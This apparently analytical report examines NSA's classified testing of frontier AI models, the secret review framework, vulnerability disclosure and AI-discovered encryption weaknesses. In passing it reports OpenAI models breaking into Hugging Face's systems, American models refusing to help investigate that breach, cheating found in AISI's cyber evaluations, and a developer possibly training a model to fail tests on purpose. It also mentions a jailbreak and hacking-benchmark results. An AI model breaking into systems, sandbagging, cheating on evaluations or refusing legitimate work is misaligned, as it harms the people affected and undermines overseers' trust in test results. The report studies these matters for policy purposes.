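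The order states that section 3 does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new AI models. But section 5 preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power to control exports. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so the order gives developers no way to appeal a designation.

The order leaves open what NSA may do with a model during the 30 days. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and "use", but the order does not limit that use to testing. A model good enough at hacking to be covered would be valuable to NSA's intelligence staff. The framework may forbid them to use it, but the government has not published the framework.

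### The June memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

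The memorandum gives NSA work under both of its missions. It directs NSA's AI Security Center, the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this help could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. The memorandum also directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their own staff, which makes NSA a customer of the companies whose models it judges.

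The memorandum also lets these agencies pressure suppliers. According to Crowell & Moring (2026), it directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A company might reasonably wonder whether declining to share its models early would count. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC argues that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

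### The Commerce Department in June

The order reduced the Commerce Department's formal role in testing. CAISI, part of Commerce's NIST, had agreements with AI companies to examine models before release. Under the order, Commerce is only consulted, through NIST. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* describes months of internal deliberation about how large a role NSA should have.

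On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI and had told it to stop publishing its test results. As recently as 1 May, CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which described significant security weaknesses. In a letter of 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, argued that these reports helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He praised NSA's expertise and did not ask for its role to shrink, but he wanted CAISI to keep working alongside it and to publish whatever it could. If CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders have no civilian government results to compare with NSA's secret ones.

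CAISI, NIST's centre, remained in public view. On 20 October NSA announced joint guidance with CAISI, CISA and others on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that their users did not intend. By then the administration was calling AI "super intelligence". NSA's centre had become the Super Intelligence Security Center, and CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The guidance sets out ten practices for organisations that test models, but it does not replace test results.

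Another part of Commerce, the Bureau of Industry and Security, soon showed that it had far more power over models than NSA. On 12 June it used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to a letter from five senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

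The government first cited an undisclosed national security concern. It later described the problem as a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Mythos 5 returned for a defined set of trusted partners on 26 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. NSA's classified benchmark was not due until August, so it could not have informed Commerce's decision. Parts of NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the dispute.

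On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. OpenAI released the model broadly after the administration gave its approval, which Axios reported on 8 July. OpenAI had agreed to wait, but Commerce had just taken a competitor's best models off the market.

By autumn the intelligence side had gained influence. On 4 October Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". As Director of National Intelligence, Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including NSA. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) thinks NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice of Clayton, though this is a journalist's inference.

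### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The National Cyber Director's office had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Data Privacy and Security Insider reports that the three sent back joint edits. The Next Web reports that the White House previewed the final version with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

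In September, 28 organisations, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the review's rules. Their letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), accepts that the government may need to withhold some parts, but argues that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could strengthen those companies' market position. Small developers cannot prepare for the review if they have not seen its rules.

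In August the White House told major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. NSA can test these models after release without the developer's permission. The exclusion spares open-weight developers a delay, but early access would be more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a company can switch off a service but cannot recall files that people have already copied.

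Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, Commerce and the Treasury, but not NSA. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) presents the group's argument that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may release and which customers get them. Allen also says that the process has no legal authority "of any kind". That goes too far for the voluntary part, since officials hardly need a statute to ask companies to cooperate. The objection is stronger against any step that forces a company to hold a model back.

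The government's first response was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026) added the qualification "very partly" in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The parties then narrowed the request, but on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

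The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes three kinds of record:

- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated 31 July
- a draft executive order of 24 May, which the government gave as the record of its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated 25 June to 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release

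The dates of the messages show that the government was clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework. The first message is from the day before GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 went to their limited groups. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, so companies apparently propose customers and officials approve them. Nobody has published the approval criteria.

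The government defends the secrecy mainly by saying that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That is plausible for the benchmark's tasks, but harder to believe for all seven pages of a framework that the White House had already shown to selected companies. Companies also have a fair claim to keep their customer lists private. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

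On 6 December, VandeHei reported that NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the process to a secret regulatory regime. The report did not name the models, its sources or the power that officials had used. If it is right, the government has been doing something close to what the order, in section 3, says it does not authorise.

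### Tester, user and customer

Tim Kosiba, NSA's deputy director, told an audience in Maryland on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use it. Defense One points out that access could mean ordinary use of a company's service, a copy on the government's computers, or a security test. Kosiba did not say which companies were taking part or whether NSA had received any unreleased model.

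NSA helps to build the test for frontier models, and its director decides which models pass the threshold. The agency also uses AI in its operations, and has reportedly experimented with using Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. Under the June memorandum, it should also be getting the best models to its staff without delay.

This gives NSA reasons to misjudge in more than one direction. A low threshold would cover more models, giving the agency a claim to see more of them early. A delay before public release would keep a strong hacking tool from rivals while NSA could already use it. But an agency that depends on a company's model might hesitate to make a ruling that could anger the company or lose the agency its access to the model, as happened to parts of NSA in June. No public evidence shows that any of these motives has affected a ruling, but outsiders have no rulings to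 examine.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic illustrates the problem. In February the Defense Department, which includes NSA, labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The Brennan Center says the judge found the designation to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

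NSA obtained exceptions that let it keep working with Anthropic, according to Defense One. So in late August the NSA director was responsible for judging Anthropic's models while NSA staff were using them and the director's own department was fighting the company in court over limits on their use. One of those limits concerns surveillance, which is NSA's work. Even if the director judged a Claude model fairly, he might be unable to convince Anthropic's customers that he had.

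### The case for a secret test

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If NSA published its tasks, foreign hackers could work out which attacks the government knows about and which it would probably miss. Hickok acknowledges this despite opposing the arrangement. Publication would also ruin the test, because the solutions could end up in the text AI companies use to train models, and a model that had seen them could score well without being a good hacker.

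Another risk is that a developer may prefer its model to fail the test, because a high score could mean a month's delay. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while leaving it dangerous at other tasks. Keeping the tasks secret makes this much harder.

Expertise is another reason to use NSA. To test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, a tester needs to know how people do it, including by unpublished methods. VandeHei calls NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models in this way. That underrates CAISI, which Budd describes as a trusted resource for the leading AI companies, but NSA surely has an advantage in judging classified attacks.

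The Congressional Research Service writes that the 30 days of early access could help officials detect vulnerabilities and routes to abuse sooner. If a new model can break a common type of hospital software, for example, the software's maker would want to know before criminals can use the model. But the Service also warns that 30 days may be too short, that developers may decline to take part, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

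These arguments justify keeping the test tasks secret and giving NSA a strong role, but not keeping everything else secret. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, how many attempts a model gets, how a developer can contest a result, and how many models have been designated so far. Developers would learn a good deal from this information, and foreign hackers very little.

### Objections to the arrangement

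Hickok, who leads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, compares Executive Order 14409 with the way the government approves medicines and checks the safety of cars. Regulators in those fields publish criteria, invite comments or keep records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments will trust NSA to certify AI systems for their use. That doubt is probably justified, because many of them remember Dual_EC_DRBG and its suspected trapdoor.

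The secrecy may also affect how models behave. The five senators recalled that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American ones refused to help. The senators suggested that American companies were "overcorrecting" because they could not tell what the government would object to. The companies may have had other reasons for restricting their models, but a developer that doesn't know the rules will tend to restrict its models more than the rules require.

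The Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the company and the government disagree about a fix. The company can formally go ahead with the release, but it would have to consider what happened to Anthropic in June. The Center argues that Congress should set testing standards and establish clear leadership and accountability, and notes that only Congress could create an independent authority to test models.

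Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, takes this argument further. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that secret standards, government approval of early customers, and Commerce's demonstration of what it could do to a company together amount to licensing in practice. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats, without anyone finding out.

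That example is speculative, and Conner's organisation opposes the administration on most things, but the main argument is still persuasive. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the government asked, and released it broadly once the government agreed. Companies need no licence, but by July they had good reason to act as if they did. The order attaches no penalties to NSA's ruling, but the ruling has force because of what another department might do next. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

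Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The senators' letter asks for much the same protections, including notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, and deadlines for decisions. These protections would help with unfair decisions more than mistaken ones, because a judge can check whether officials followed a procedure more easily than whether a hacking benchmark measures the right thing.

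### Separate assessors

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are private, non-profit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The government agencies would still make the final decision.

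A simple invented example shows the sort of error that an assessor could catch. Suppose that the benchmark has 100 tasks, that a model must solve 60 of them to be covered, and that a particular model has a 58% chance of solving each. It should fall just short. But if the tasks are independent, the number it solves will vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.58 × 0.42) ≈ 4.9 tasks.

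The model will therefore reach 60 about 38% of the time by luck. With 400 tasks and a threshold of 240, the figure falls to about 22%. An assessor who repeated the test could notice the result was unstable and recommend more tasks or more runs. The assessor could also check whether the tasks resembled real attacks and whether testers had given each company's model the same tools and time.

The centres have cleared staff and secure facilities, so the tasks could stay secret. Their contracts restrict outside work, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. Liu expects the extra step to take time and resources but considers this manageable. The step could still be hard to fit within a 30-day limit, especially if the assessor and NSA disagreed in the last week.

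The proposal's main weakness is that the assessors would be independent of AI companies but not of the government. The Defense Department would choose them, and several already work for the agencies whose judgment they would check. NSA sponsors one of Liu's suggestions, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Such a centre could find technical mistakes and report them to NSA. It would be less likely to report that NSA had set the threshold low to see more models, and under the proposal NSA could overrule it anyway.

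A few additions would make the assessors more useful. NSA should not choose or fund the centre that reviews its benchmark. The assessor should send its findings to the congressional intelligence committees as well as to NSA, and the director should have to give written reasons for rejecting them. The findings and the reasons could both be classified. The public would still have to take the results on trust, but the committees, which are outside the executive branch, would know when NSA and the assessor had disagreed.

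Liu's other proposal is easier to carry out. NIST would consult NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A water company might qualify because it runs essential equipment and has staff who can repair the flaws a model finds. Publishing these criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark, and a rejected company could at least see which requirement it had failed to meet.

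## Software and encryption flaws found by AI: fix or exploit

The AI models that NSA evaluates can find unrepaired software flaws. Each Five Eyes country has an equities process for deciding whether to report such flaws or keep them for intelligence use, but these processes all date from when people found flaws one at a time.

### How the American process works

The United States has had an equities process since 2010 but kept most of its rules secret until November 2017, when the White House published a charter. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the charter as a response to calls for openness, which had grown after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked top-secret NSA attack tools.

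Under the charter, an Equities Review Board decides the disputed cases. Ten bodies have seats: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the CIA. NSA attends as part of the Defense Department, with staff from both its missions. It also runs the board's secretariat, so it sees every flaw an agency submits.

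A case goes through these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a new flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more to object.
3. If the agencies' experts cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to the board, which meets monthly and votes if it cannot reach consensus. The losing side can appeal to the National Security Council.
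4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reviews the case every year.

The criteria fall into four groups. The defensive criteria cover how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police and military work, including whether there is another way to get the same information. It also considers the effect on American companies and on relations with other countries. The charter assigns no weights to the criteria, so two boards could follow it and still reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

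Under the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), the US government discloses software flaws by default, "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. Rob Joyce, who then ran the process and had previously led NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that they help against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

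The exceptions are broad. An agreement with a foreign government or a private company, such as a non-disclosure agreement, can limit what the board may disclose. The process also excludes badly configured equipment and products designed without security features. The charter covers flaws unknown to the maker, so it excludes any flaw that someone has already reported to the maker.

### The other four countries

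GCHQ published Britain's version of the process in 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw first and passes difficult cases to a board, which the NCSC usually chairs. The NCSC's chief executive heads the committee that oversees the process. As in the United States, the default is to disclose, and GCHQ reviews each flaw it keeps at least once a year. Although the NCSC's role is defensive, it is part of GCHQ, and British counterparts of the US Commerce Department have no permanent seat. GCHQ exempts flaws it received from a foreign partner that has already put them through a similar procedure.

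Australia's ASD and Canada's CSE published their versions in 2019, and each decides largely within the agency whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. ASD discloses flaws by default but may keep one that offers a new way to collect foreign intelligence, and an independent inspector-general can examine those decisions. At CSE, staff from the intelligence and protective sides assess each flaw together. New Zealand has published the least about its procedure. In all three countries, the organisation that would use the flaw has much more control over the decision than NSA formally has in the United States.

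### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. It could take over another computer on the network without a password or any action by its user. Former officials told the *Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and had collected a great deal of intelligence with it. They said staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep secret.

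NSA lost control of the tool. The Shadow Brokers began publishing its material in August 2016, and by January 2017 they were advertising Windows tools. NSA warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March. The group published EternalBlue itself on 14 April. On 12 May, 59 days after the fix, a program called WannaCry used the same flaw to spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June an attack called NotPetya, which both governments attributed to Russia's military, used the same flaw and did more damage.

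WannaCry's victims had not installed the patch, and some were running versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported, so earlier disclosure would not have protected everyone. But if NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, far more computers would have been patched by 2017, and criminals would have had no NSA tool to copy. The board's criteria cover the chance that a rival will discover a flaw independently, but not the chance that someone will take the finished tool from NSA, as happened with EternalBlue. It is not publicly known whether the board ever considered EternalBlue.

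### Why disclosure rates prove little

The NSA wrote in 2015 that it had historically released more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, in products made or used in the United States. It said the rest included flaws the makers had fixed first. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later published a one-page report on 2023, when the agencies disclosed 39 flaws, ten of them from cases the board had first considered in earlier years. The office did not publish how many flaws the agencies withheld.

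These figures suggest that disclosure is the usual outcome. But if NSA reviewed 1,000 flaws and released 91% of them, up to 90 would remain, and one flaw like EternalBlue can do more harm than hundreds in obscure products. The rate also ignores timing. NSA exploited the EternalBlue flaw for years before telling Microsoft about it, yet a simple count could record the case as a disclosure. The count also leaves out flaws that never enter the process because of an exception.

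### Flaws in bulk

Anthropic's Mythos models made flaws much easier to find, and other developers soon had models with similar abilities. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

A board that meets monthly could not review every disputed flaw if AI models found thousands of flaws a month. Suppose the review process receives 2,000 flaws a month from AI models and agencies disagree about 5% of them. The board would have 100 cases at each meeting, and at ten minutes a case the meeting would last almost 17 hours. Officials would have to write general rules or let software sort the cases, and whoever wrote the rules would in effect make most of the decisions.

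Secrets also last for less time. In 2017, RAND researchers who had studied about 200 unpublished flaws estimated that outsiders discover some 5.7% of a stockpile each year. At that rate, outsiders would find about a quarter of the flaws within five years:

1 − 0.943⁵ ≈ 0.25

If AI raised the yearly rate of discovery to 50%, a hypothetical figure, outsiders would find 97% of the flaws in the same time. An agency that kept a flaw secret would then leave domestic users exposed, because outsiders would almost certainly find it too. The flaw would also be less useful to spies, who could exploit it only briefly.

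The case for disclosure depends partly on whether flaws are sparse or dense, a question the security analyst Dan Geer raised in 2014. If they are sparse, each repair makes a product noticeably safer. If they are dense, an attacker with a good model finds another one, so disclosure deprives an intelligence agency of a flaw it could exploit while protecting hardly anybody. The answer probably differs between products. A small, carefully written program may run out of serious flaws after a few months of AI scanning, but a forty-year-old hospital system may not.

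Software makers can also be overwhelmed by the number of flaws reported to them. Two volunteers who maintain a free software library cannot repair 300 flaws in a week, and attackers can learn from every published repair what is wrong with copies that users have not updated. Someone has to decide which flaws to fix first, so a report may wait months for good reasons. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell such a delay from one that intelligence staff had wanted.

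### The clearinghouse

The government's response to this flood is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form within 30 days. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. Under the order, the clearinghouse discovers and checks flaws, coordinates repairs and distributes them by priority. It also "coordinates and deconflicts" scanning, presumably to keep several teams from searching the same software or disrupting the same hospital's network.

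The NSA has a small formal role, since the Treasury only has to consult it, along with CISA and the National Cyber Director. But the Treasury has little technical expertise and, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, so it will probably depend on the bodies it consults. The Service also says it is unclear how the technical work is divided. Little is publicly known about how the clearinghouse has operated since the July deadline.

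Even a purely defensive clearinghouse would be useful to an intelligence agency. Its list of unrepaired flaws would show which products were open to attack and for how long, and its scanning schedule would show which of the agency's own secret flaws others were about to find. An agency with influence over priorities could also delay a repair it found inconvenient without asking the equities board. Section 2(d) does not forbid any of this, though there is no evidence that NSA has done it.

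### Does the equities process apply?

The government can now learn of flaws by two new routes, the clearinghouse and the voluntary testing of unreleased models. The order does not mention the equities process in connection with either. The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, which on a plain reading includes learning of it from a company.

The details make this less certain:

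- **The company has already told the maker.** The flaw is no longer unknown to the maker, so the charter does not require a review. NSA could still use the flaw until the repair reached its targets.
- **The company has told only the government.** The charter's general wording covers the flaw. But the order makes early access to models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", and an agreement of that kind could trigger the charter's exception for private partners.
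- **Government testers find the flaw by running the company's model.** This looks like an ordinary government discovery, and it should go through the process unless the access agreement restricts what the government may do with the results.

No public rule appears to settle the matter. The framework for model testing might contain one, but the government has refused to release it. This is a serious gap, because a company that shares a flaw to get it fixed cannot tell whether it has also given NSA a new way into foreign networks. The White House could close the gap by publishing a one-sentence rule that every unrepaired flaw from either route must be reported to the maker of the affected product by a fixed date unless the board votes otherwise.

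### Mythos at NSA

The NSA has already used Mythos for both of its missions. Defense One, citing an August 2026 report in the *New York Times*, describes the work as experimental. According to current and former officials, the agency used the model to test the defences of US military networks and examined how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

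These two tasks can easily turn up the same flaw. If Mythos finds a flaw in a brand of router while testing an American base, and a Chinese ministry uses that brand, NSA has to choose between getting the flaw fixed and using it to get into the ministry's network. The charter plainly covers this choice when the flaw is in the router's software and the maker doesn't know about it. If the ministry has left a default password in place, the process does not apply, and few people would expect NSA to warn it.

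The reporting does not establish that NSA used Mythos to break into any of the four countries' networks, or that it kept secret a flaw the model had found. Kosiba, NSA's deputy director, said that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. Those checks cover surveillance law and NSA's internal rules, not whether NSA will tell a router maker about a flaw in its product.

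### Weaknesses in encryption

A program's maker can repair a flaw in it, but fixing a weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method means replacing the method in every product that uses it, which takes years. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses of this kind that affect "some of the cryptography that protects the internet".

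These findings are unrelated to the results Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the basis of the post-quantum standards. Anthropic had shown that work to outside cryptographers as well as the government before publishing it. The timing caused a good deal of confusion. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the government's warning of 2 December to the lattice research. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the two were "not in the same ballpark".

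| Date | Who disclosed something | To whom | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not public | Anthropic and OpenAI | US government | The weaknesses they had found |
| Not public | US partner agency | Britain's NCSC | The discovery, through classified channels |
| 2 December | NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | The public | AI companies had found something affecting encryption in use; no "immediate and widespread threat" |
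| 2 December | NSA | Operators of classified and military networks | Advice to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption |
| 3 December | NCSC | The public | The discovery was "new" and "valid" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The public | They were the finders; the post-quantum standards were unaffected |

None of them named the affected methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse referred questions about the discoverers and the secrecy to the NSA. Britain may not have been free to answer them. Its equities process may not have applied, because GCHQ makes an exception for flaws that come from partners.

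NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, said little publicly. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) notes that NIST's 3 December statement expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards but did not seem to address the secret findings. NIST did promise an earlier date for retiring older methods. Soghoian found NSA the most useful source of technical information, although many cryptographers distrust the agency.

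### What an agency could do in the interval

The companies reported the weaknesses "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of discovery. The only public clue to the length of the interval is indirect. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that, at NSA's request, Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and Google's since November. If Anthropic stopped because of what it had found, NSA knew at least a month before the public did. But the sources did not make that connection, and Anthropic may have paused for another reason.

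An intelligence agency could use such an interval in several ways. It could:

- search its recordings for old messages that it might now be able to read
- record more traffic while foreign targets still use the weak method
- move its own government's most sensitive systems to safety before rivals learn of the problem
- influence how much the public learns and when

NSA has publicly done the third, by telling the operators of its most sensitive networks to hurry. The companies have confirmed something close to the fourth by saying they consulted the government on "what to disclose and when". There is no public evidence of the first two, which may even be impossible, because an attack based on a real mathematical weakness can still require far too much computing power to carry out. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) notes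 that nobody has revealed whether the findings break the affected methods or merely weaken the assumptions behind them.

Whitehouse gave one hint, saying he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That is reassuring for bank customers, but if only a well-funded state could use the weakness, NSA is one of the few organisations that could.

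NSA may also have known about the weaknesses already, just as it knew in the 1970s about an attack on ciphers that academics published much later. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", and Soghoian considers it a key question who found them first. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which is some evidence against NSA having known already. But he had heard about it from an American partner and may not know everything NSA knows.

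### Warning people without helping attackers

The charter lets the board choose a course between full disclosure and silence, such as advising people how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or telling allied governments in secret. The government's actions in December fit this description well, though it is not publicly known whether the board considered the findings.

Partial disclosure was a reasonable choice. The replacement for the weak methods already exists, so an organisation can protect itself without knowing which method is affected or how the attack works. The three agencies also published a warning within months, whereas NSA kept EternalBlue secret for years. Foreign governments can follow the advice too, so an agency that wanted only to collect intelligence would have preferred no warning at all.

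But the secrecy caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes conflicting messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while cryptocurrencies plunged. A US official said that people did not have to hoard food. Soghoian expects a rushed replacement of encryption to cost more than a planned one and to knock important systems offline. A hospital that can afford to replace only half of its equipment in 2027 would need to know which half to replace.

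Naming the affected methods would help that hospital without revealing the attack, but it would also show rival laboratories which methods to target with their models. Before AI, such a hint might have saved a foreign team a few years, and it may now save weeks. The best argument for the silence is this risk, but the argument weakens as time passes. In its advice of 2 December, the NSA told operators to remove several unapproved methods without saying that any was broken, and experts immediately began drawing conclusions from the list. A capable foreign service has surely done the same.

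Organisations that know about the findings have set different deadlines for moving to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought theirs forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. The NCSC has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, but insists that this deadline is not optional. The companies are unusually attractive targets and can change their software quickly, so the difference does not prove that the NCSC is underplaying the danger. Ordinary organisations still have no way to judge which example to follow.

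### NSA's proposed first look

NSA wants to control later discoveries more tightly. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the agency may require researchers to hold security clearances and to show it their findings first. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, the possible rules would also limit commercial use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption. These were still proposals in early December. Soghoian writes that NSA has already "shut down" the research, while Faisal's summary describes companies pausing at its request. After the June export controls, a company might see little difference between such a request and an order.

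A first look gives the government time to protect critical systems before an attack becomes public. Clearances would make leaks less likely, and most of the damage from EternalBlue resulted from a leak. But a researcher with a clearance generally needs the government's permission to publish, so NSA would gain much of the control over cryptographic research that its director failed to get from Congress in the late 1970s.

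The companies have accepted part of this and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They oppose stopping the research itself, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a capable foreign laboratory could find them too.

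NSA could get the defensive benefit of seeing findings first without having sole control over what happens to them. The rule could require NSA to pass each finding to NIST within a few days and set a date after which the finders may publish unless the equities board objects.

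## Civilian testers, overseers and foreign governments as checks

NSA's model tests are classified, but civilian institutes test some of the same models and publish what they find. The most active is Britain's AISI, which is part of DSIT, the science department, rather than GCHQ. It has an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and AI companies let it examine models before release.

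AISI nevertheless has close ties to the intelligence agencies. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, though by November Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running it. The UK government told Parliament in 2025 that AISI would work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership that includes GCHQ. AISI and the NCSC have written together about using AI in cyber defence. AISI also says the two regularly divide the work, with AISI measuring how fast models are improving at hacking and the NCSC advising businesses.

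### A published test

In April 2026, AISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which requires a model to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks of this kind, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

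The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. Mythos finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

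AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no defenders and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos also failed a test involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack a factory.

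AISI published the number of attempts, so readers can see how uncertain the headline result is. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If NSA designated a model after a similar test, its developer might learn the score, but outsiders could not check whether the evidence supported the designation.

AISI has also published faults in its own work. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and it has twice had to revise its estimate of how fast models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend as well.

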